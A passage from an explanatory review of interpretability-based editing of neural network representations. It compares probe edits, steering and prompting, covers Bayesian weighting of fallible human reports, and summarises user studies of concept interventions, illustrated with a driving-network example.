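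Grant and colleagues therefore tried penalizing the distance from z' to the average of natural representations that have the desired values, instead of the distance from z' to the original z. In a small artificial task, training their editing method with this penalty alone reduced the gap between edited and natural representations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still produced the intended output more than 99% of the time. In a separate test, edits with smaller gaps tended to carry over better to new classes. In a language model, a light version of the penalty also brought edited representations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate.

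This remedy is more promising than limiting the edit's size, but the researchers stress that a smaller gap only lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway. The remedy also requires enough labelled examples to find natural representations with the right combination of values. If a passenger reports a car in the rain, these would be representations of rainy roads with cars.

### Would it be better to tell the model in words?

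Writing the request in the prompt is a simple baseline for judging edits to a language model's representations. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several editing methods with this baseline in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tried to make four language models mention one of ten topics, such as chess, coffee or yoga, while completing open-ended prompts like "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

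Their main measure, the intervention success rate, is the share of completions that mention the topic. They also had another language model rate each completion's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. These ratings correlated fairly well with those of human readers (0.71 to 0.94). To compare edits of different kinds, they divided the length of each edit by the length of the original representation.

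Every linear probe identified its topic with 100% accuracy on both training and test sentences, but large edits were needed to make the models bring up the topic, both with the probes and with steering vectors made from differences between averages. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant patterns in the 200 pairs of example sentences. With the yoga probe, an edit 0.7 times as long as the representation made one model write about sitting in a yoga studio. At 1.1 times, the model only repeated "the one and only".

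Edits made with the logit lens and the tuned lens were the most successful, working about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one point of normal. Both methods interpret a hidden representation through the table of weights the model uses to choose its next word. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than either, and prompting was also generally better for religious language, gendered language and writing in French.

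Shafran and Geva found a likely reason for the loss of coherence. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an edit added went to the 2.5% of words that were already most likely. Getting the models to produce other words required edits strong enough to damage the text. An instruction in the prompt, by contrast, changes which words are likely.

More recent methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering models towards particular concepts, has become a common test. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduced a method that scored 48 to 70% higher on AxBench than the best earlier way of editing representations. Prompting still did better on that benchmark, but the new method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained edits to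 imitate the effect of a prompt, with a different strength for each word. These edits compared well with prompting on AxBench, although prompting was better at conveying complex instructions.

If a user can type a fact into a language model, it still makes sense to try prompting first. The passenger can't do this because the driving network doesn't accept text. The tests also measured whether a model would take up a topic or style, not whether it would use a correct fact to make a better decision.

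### Does an accurate probe give a usable handle?

The yoga probes were perfectly accurate but worked poorly for control. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot models that turn images and instructions into actions, defines three terms that help describe this gap. A property is decodable if a probe can read it. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after the researchers change the input, for example by moving the object the robot has to pick up. It is steerable if editing the representation produces the actions the model would have chosen if the input had really changed.

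Steerability is a demanding standard because testing for it also reveals an edit's side effects. A developer could test it in a driving network using pairs of simulated images that differ only in whether a car is present. Editing a car into the network's representation of the empty road should change its driving command to the one it gives for the image with the car.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (May 2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reported that a linear probe could detect whether a language model's written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong, but they could not use this signal to correct the mistakes. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B. When prompted, the model's confidence ratings were almost as high for its wrong solutions as for its right ones, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5.

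The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal:

- Removing the probe's "error" direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a strong edit lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- Choosing the solution that the probe rated best out of 12 gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.
- Asking the model to revise solutions that the probe had flagged gave no real improvement.
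- Blending in hidden representations from a correct solution reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero at one strength.

The paper's conclusion that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Only the first and last attempts changed the model's representations. In the final experiment, subtracting the error direction also raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All of that model's scores are close to multiples of 1/15, which suggests that there were 15 problems and the gain was two answers. That is too little to establish whether the edit works.

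Other evidence suggests that some readable signals do affect a model's output. When Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth probe's whole direction from a language model, the model's answer changed on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% when they removed random features. In *ChainSearch* (2026), probes could predict early in a chain of reasoning whether the answer would be right, but the paper cautions that the probe's direction may not be the best one for steering.

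In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas reported a much larger effect from editing. They had two language models answer questions from 25 tasks, first with written reasoning and then directly. They inserted each hidden state from the reasoning into the direct run and recorded whether the model now answered correctly. A linear probe distinguished the states that led to correct answers from those that didn't, with an average AUROC of 0.84 on one model and 0.80 on the other.

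For each question, they averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They then rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction, without changing the state's norm.

| Average accuracy | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, edited with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
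| Direct answer, edited with the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

The edited models wrote about a tenth as much as they did when reasoning in full. But the researchers needed the correct answer to build each direction, because they used it to decide which states had worked. They tested an average of about 185 states per question on LLaMA, so some could have produced the right answer by luck, especially on yes-or-no questions. The 85% therefore shows only how much an edit can do when somebody already knows the answer. A program that tried to predict the direction from the question alone gave no improvement.

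The researchers also avoided using the probes' weights for the edits. The typical cosine similarity between the weights and the direction in which successful and failed states differed was only 0.30 on LLaMA and 0.23 on Qwen. The weights also varied more when the researchers trained the probe on different questions.

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Yuan and colleagues applied one "less error" direction to every problem, and it did little. Mehrafarin and Konstas also saw no gain from a direction that was the same for every question in a task. The large gains came only from directions that carried information about the particular question, such as "there is a car on the left" rather than "you are making a mistake." An accurate probe can therefore help with an edit if the person has specific information to write in, but its weights may still be a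 poor choice of direction.

### Editing without a probe

One way to avoid a mismatch between the probe and the network is to do without the probe. In May 2026, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, proposed using the model's own output instead. To change a subject from singular to plural, their method, HDMI, calculates the margin between the scores of two possible next words:

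margin = score of "are" − score of "is"

The software then changes the hidden representation by gradient ascent, in small steps that raise the score for "are" relative to the score for "is". In the last layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the representation, so the gradient is the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is". In an earlier layer, the software calculates the gradient back through all the later layers, so the edit follows a direction that affects their output.

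Subtracting the score for "is" matters because an edit designed only to raise "are" could also raise "is". If the weights for "is" were twice those for "are", for example, the edit would raise "is" twice as much. In a test on LLaMA 3 8B, using the margin (the score for "are" minus the score for "is") instead of the score for "are" alone increased reliability from 0.78 to 0.87.

Khorasani and colleagues used the same measures as Canby and colleagues, and a similar set of Wikipedia sentences.

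| Method, on LLaMA 3 8B | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

HDMI was also the most reliable method on most of the other grammatical tasks, but on one involving a missing subject, it scored 0.63 on LLaMA while FGSM scored 0.96. On the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI beat AlterRep by more in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, scoring 0.89 to AlterRep's 0.49. HDMI needs no labelled examples to make an edit, and its performance doesn't depend on the quality of a trained probe.

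One drawback of HDMI is that the user has to know which output should become more likely. This is easy when the output is a verb, but in a car, choosing the output means giving a command. In the last layer, the edit does little more than change the two scores, which software could do directly. The researchers also judged the edits only by validation probes, not by the text the models then produced. Because HDMI optimises the output, it may be more likely than a probe-based edit to exploit hidden pathways when used in earlier layers.

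A version of HDMI for editing text looks several words ahead, so that earlier words can fit a later change. When a user changed "was" to "were" in a sentence about a man, the model also changed "he" to "we". But in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag, changing "his" to "her" left the earlier words "the boy" as they were, even though the next sentence began with "She".

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, avoid specifying an output. They train a small function to move hidden representations towards the region that desirable text normally occupies, which also addresses the risk of producing abnormal representations. Their method made several language models more truthful than other editing methods did. But truthfulness is a quality the developer wants in every answer. To use this approach to report a nearby car, the developer would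 need representations from roads with cars, and so would still have to label examples, as for a probe.

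## What happens when a person supplies the information?

A passenger can mistake a reflection for headlights, or a parked car for a moving one, but the basic editing procedure makes no allowance for such mistakes. Under Tucker and colleagues' stopping rule, the software tries to make a yes-or-no probe assign more than 99.9% probability to whatever the person reported. This did no harm in their experiments, where a program supplied only true reports. Their hybrid policy takes in both the person's observation and the agent's, but the method has no way to weigh one against the other.

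Laguna and colleagues point out that the values a user writes in may reflect the user's beliefs rather than the truth. Their setting λ, which controls how far an edit moves the representation, also limits the damage from a false report. But it weakens the effect of true reports too, and it has the same value for an experienced radiologist as for a medical student.

### Weighing the report against the network

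Suppose the probe gives "car nearby" a probability of 30%, and a passenger who is right 90% of the time says there is a car. This passenger reports a car in 90% of the cases where there is one and in 10% of the cases where there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a car is now

(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27/0.34 ≈ 79%

The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that there is a car start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The passenger's report multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives odds of 3.86, or a probability of 79%. The table shows the result for other passengers, and for a network that starts with a much lower probability of a car.

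| How often the person is right | Probability of a car if the network gave 30% | If the network gave 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 3% |
| 90% | 79% | 16% |
| 99% | 98% | 67% |

All these figures assume that the passenger and the network make their mistakes independently. If the passenger is watching the car's camera image on a screen, the same glare can cause errors in both. If the passenger only repeats what the car's display shows, the report adds no information and the probability should stay at 30%.

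A single figure for reliability can also be misleading. A cautious passenger might mention only half of the nearby cars, but report a car that isn't there 1% of the time. This passenger misses far more cars than the first one, but their report of a car multiplies the odds that it is there by 50, raising the probability from 30% to 96%.

### Writing in a probability

The software could use 0.79 as the target s' instead of 1. The usual loss for a yes-or-no probe accepts fractions, and its gradient is still (p − s')w, which is zero when the probe's output p reaches 0.79, so the edit settles there. Only the stopping rule has to change. With this target the loss never falls below 0.51, so the software should stop when p is close to s' rather than when the loss is close to zero.

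With a linear probe, the edit can be computed without a loop. The probe's logit is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 9 means adding ln 9, or about 2.2, to the logit. The smallest edit that does this is 2.2w/‖w‖², whatever the image. For the probe with weights (2, 1), it adds (0.88, 0.44) to z. Because adding a fixed multiple of the probe's weights ignores where the representation started, it is a crude way to write in a fact known with certainty, but it is exactly what Bayes' rule requires for a report of known reliability.

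This works only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that there is a car in 30% of the cases where it gives 30%. Suppose an overconfident probe gives 2% when the true figure is 30%. The calculation then produces 16% instead of 79%, and the passenger's car may drive on despite a warning from a passenger who is usually right. A developer can compare the probe's probabilities with actual frequencies on labelled images. But a probe that is well calibrated on clear days may be badly calibrated in glare, which is when the passenger is most likely to be needed.

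Calibrating the probe also doesn't determine how the later layers will respond. A representation that the probe scores at 79% may lie between those of roads with cars and those of roads without, and so be unlike anything the network normally computes. A classifier can avoid this by making two full edits, one for "yes" and one for "no", running M₊ on both, and averaging the output probabilities with weights of 0.79 and 0.21. A car can't average braking and driving on, so its software would have to compare how bad each possible mistake would be. Soft targets for fallible reports are a reasonable proposal, but Laguna and colleagues tested only true reports.

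### How well do people judge their own certainty?

People could also tell the software how sure they are. Collins, Raman and colleagues tested this in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), using concept bottleneck models and a variant that represents each concept as a list of numbers. They recruited 89 people online to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour or beak shape, participants picked the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 feature descriptions.

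Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though this was easier because many options were obviously wrong, such as a purple bird. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people gave unlikely options too little probability and likely options too much, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Because this error is regular, software could partly correct it by moving extreme answers towards the middle before using them.

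Writing these answers into the models sometimes corrected a wrong species prediction and sometimes made a correct one wrong. Models trained only on definite concept values performed poorly when given uncertain ones, and training on uncertain values helped to a limited extent. An older set of labels for the same birds recorded people's confidence more vaguely, as guessing, probably right or definitely right. With those labels, the benefit of the corrections depended, sometimes dramatically, on the number the researchers chose to represent "probably".

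Some of the harm may have come from the software replacing the model's probability with the person's instead of combining the two. If someone can't see a bird's back and answers 50%, the software discards the model's estimate, even if that was 95% and correct. Under Bayes' rule, an answer that favours neither possibility should leave the estimate unchanged.

Plainly false reports do more harm. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) deliberately gave models wrong values for some concepts and found that even low error rates caused a marked extra loss of accuracy. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the bottleneck models that gained more from correct values also lost more from incorrect ones. This supports the worry that tuning an ordinary network to respond to edits would also make a doctor's mistakes more harmful.

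### Which question should the software ask?

A doctor has limited time, so software that asks for information should ask for what matters most. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that making corrections in a well-chosen order could cut the error to less than a tenth of a standard baseline's error after the same number of corrections. The advantage varied considerably with how the corrections were grouped.

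*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a rule that shows what a good choice depends on. It gives each unchecked concept k the score

q(1 − q) × |h₁ − h₀|/cost

where q is the predicted probability of the concept, and h₁ and h₀ are the probabilities of the final answer with the concept set to 1 and to 0. The software asks about the concept with the highest score, writes in the true value and recalculates. It stops when the model is sure enough of its answer, when no remaining concept would change that answer, or when it has used up its allowance of questions.

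For example, suppose a driving network gives a 30% probability that a car is nearby and a 50% probability that the road is wet. A nearby car would change the probability of braking by 0.8, and a wet road would change it by 0.1. If both questions take the same effort to answer, the scores are 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168 for the car and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 for the road. The software should ask about the car, even though the network is less uncertain about the car than about the road.

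Laguna and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of which concepts to correct also matters when a probe edits an ordinary network. On photographs of animals, starting with the concepts whose predictions were most uncertain improved an untuned network's answers faster than correcting concepts at random.

Although asking helps when a network is unsure, these rules are poorly suited to the confident mistakes that probe-based intervention was meant to fix. If the network has missed a car completely and gives it a probability of 2%, q(1 − q) is only 0.02, so the software will probably ask about something else, and the passenger still has to notice the mistake and speak up.

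The rules above also assume that the person's answers are correct. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to predict when a person is more likely to be right than the model, with an adjustable penalty for each question. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model referred only five of 112 concepts to a person, including the underparts, which grass partly hid. The answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one. Across the whole set of birds, though, the option to refer concepts brought no advantage when the simulated person was sometimes wrong about them. Those simulated mistakes were based on the uncertainty that real annotators had recorded.

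In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) developed a method that takes into account that some questions cost more than others. They note that it still needs testing with real people, since interface design and psychological factors may affect the results.

### Do people make the right corrections?

The largest test with real people used bottleneck models. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 363 people sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another 342 sort photographs of sparrows into two species. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of help.

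| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts the user can change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts may have helped a little, but being able to change them added almost nothing on average. The best groups were only three points more accurate than the model alone.

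One reason is that people left most of the model's mistakes in place. About 35% of those who could change a concept never did. In the sparrow task, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, which included vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", they changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones.

In the sparrow task, participants who changed at least one concept were 86% accurate, significantly better than the 79% of people who saw only the model's answer. But this comparison leaves out inactive people from only one of the groups, and those who bother to change concepts may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out participants who made no changes didn't affect the result in the email task. That isn't a strong argument, since care may help more with unfamiliar birds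 than with familiar kinds of email.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) also used bottleneck models. Twelve dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to the model's concepts. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other five.

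The clinicians' changes generally left the model's concepts at least as accurate as before, but its diagnoses did not improve, and only 14 of the 93 changes altered a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weights the concepts differently than people would. A doctor may therefore spend time correcting findings that hardly affect the diagnosis, which is another reason for the software to indicate which ones matter.

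Users also made many changes to see how the model would react, rather than to report something. The researchers counted a change as a correction if the user moved a concept's slider once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. By this measure, about half of the clinicians' changes were experiments. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack, some of them with a model whose concepts they could change, and about two-thirds of the changes were experiments. The measure also counts a change as an experiment if the user chose a middle value to report that a concept was probably present. An interface for a real car or hospital would need to separate hypothetical changes ("what if there were a car?") from reports ("there is a car").

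Neither study edited an ordinary network, so their findings only partly apply to probes. In either case, somebody has to notice a wrong value, know the right one and take the trouble to enter it, and there is no obvious reason people would do this better with a probe. But in a bottleneck model the final layers have to use the corrected concepts, whereas an edit made with a probe may not affect the later layers at all. A probe can also misread a network that has represented the car correctly, and the passenger would then be correcting a mistake that only the probe had made. In both studies the person gave the final answer, while Tucker and colleagues want the network to choose the action.

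### Letting people edit a chatbot's picture of them

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses probes on an ordinary network, the language model LLaMa2Chat-13B. A dashboard beside the chat shows linear probes' estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. If an estimate is wrong, the user can click to set it to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot rewrites its answer. To make the change, the software adds a fixed multiple of a probe's weights to the hidden representations at ten of the model's layers, for every word of the answer.

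The researchers trained separate probes for reading and for writing. The reading probes used a sentence added to the conversation, "I think the gender of this user is", while the writing probes used the end of the user's own message. The writing probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes (91 to 96%, compared with 94 to 98%), but their edits were more effective. Another language model correctly matched two answers to the edits that produced them in 93 to 100% of test questions, compared with 80 to 93% when the edits were made with the reading probes.

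Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the chatbot to choose an outfit for a party, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. They tried it without the dashboard, with a dashboard they could only read, and with one they could change. After six exchanges, the dashboard's readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the readings were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

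Participants liked having control. They rated their wish to use the buttons at 6 out of 7, and five said without being asked that clicking was easier than describing themselves in a prompt. The dashboard's readings also seemed to reflect something the model used. The chatbot was suggesting dresses to one man when the dashboard wrongly showed him as female. However, five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy.

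People are usually right about their own age and gender, so treating the report as certain makes more sense here than in traffic. But the study also found that a true report can make the answer worse. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that those settings didn't match her profile. When another participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his requested ten-day trip to eight days. If a network has learned a stereotype, an accurate edit will make it apply the stereotype more reliably.

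The study measured what people thought of the dashboard, not whether it helped them make better decisions. It also didn't compare the buttons with typing the same facts into the chat, the obvious alternative for a language model, though that comparison would have been easy to make.

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a different way to edit an ordinary network. Their tool uses a sparse autoencoder to split the representations of the image model CLIP into components, and lets the user turn each one up or down. One task was to correct misclassifications caused by words written on the images. The other was to correct the model's tendency to assign women lower-status jobs. All eight participants corrected the model's answers in both tasks, taking an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second.

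However, the tool showed participants the right answer, and they could keep making changes until the model gave it. One participant fixed the first problem on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong. Used this way, an edit is an indirect way to control the output. The same could happen in a car if passengers saw the planned action after each report and kept changing their reports until they liked the action.

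Only one of the eight understood what the sliders did. Four thought the sliders adjusted the network's weights, and another thought they fine-tuned it. A passenger needs to know how long an edit lasts, though not how it works. Someone who believes that one report has permanently improved the car's vision may not make another at the next junction.
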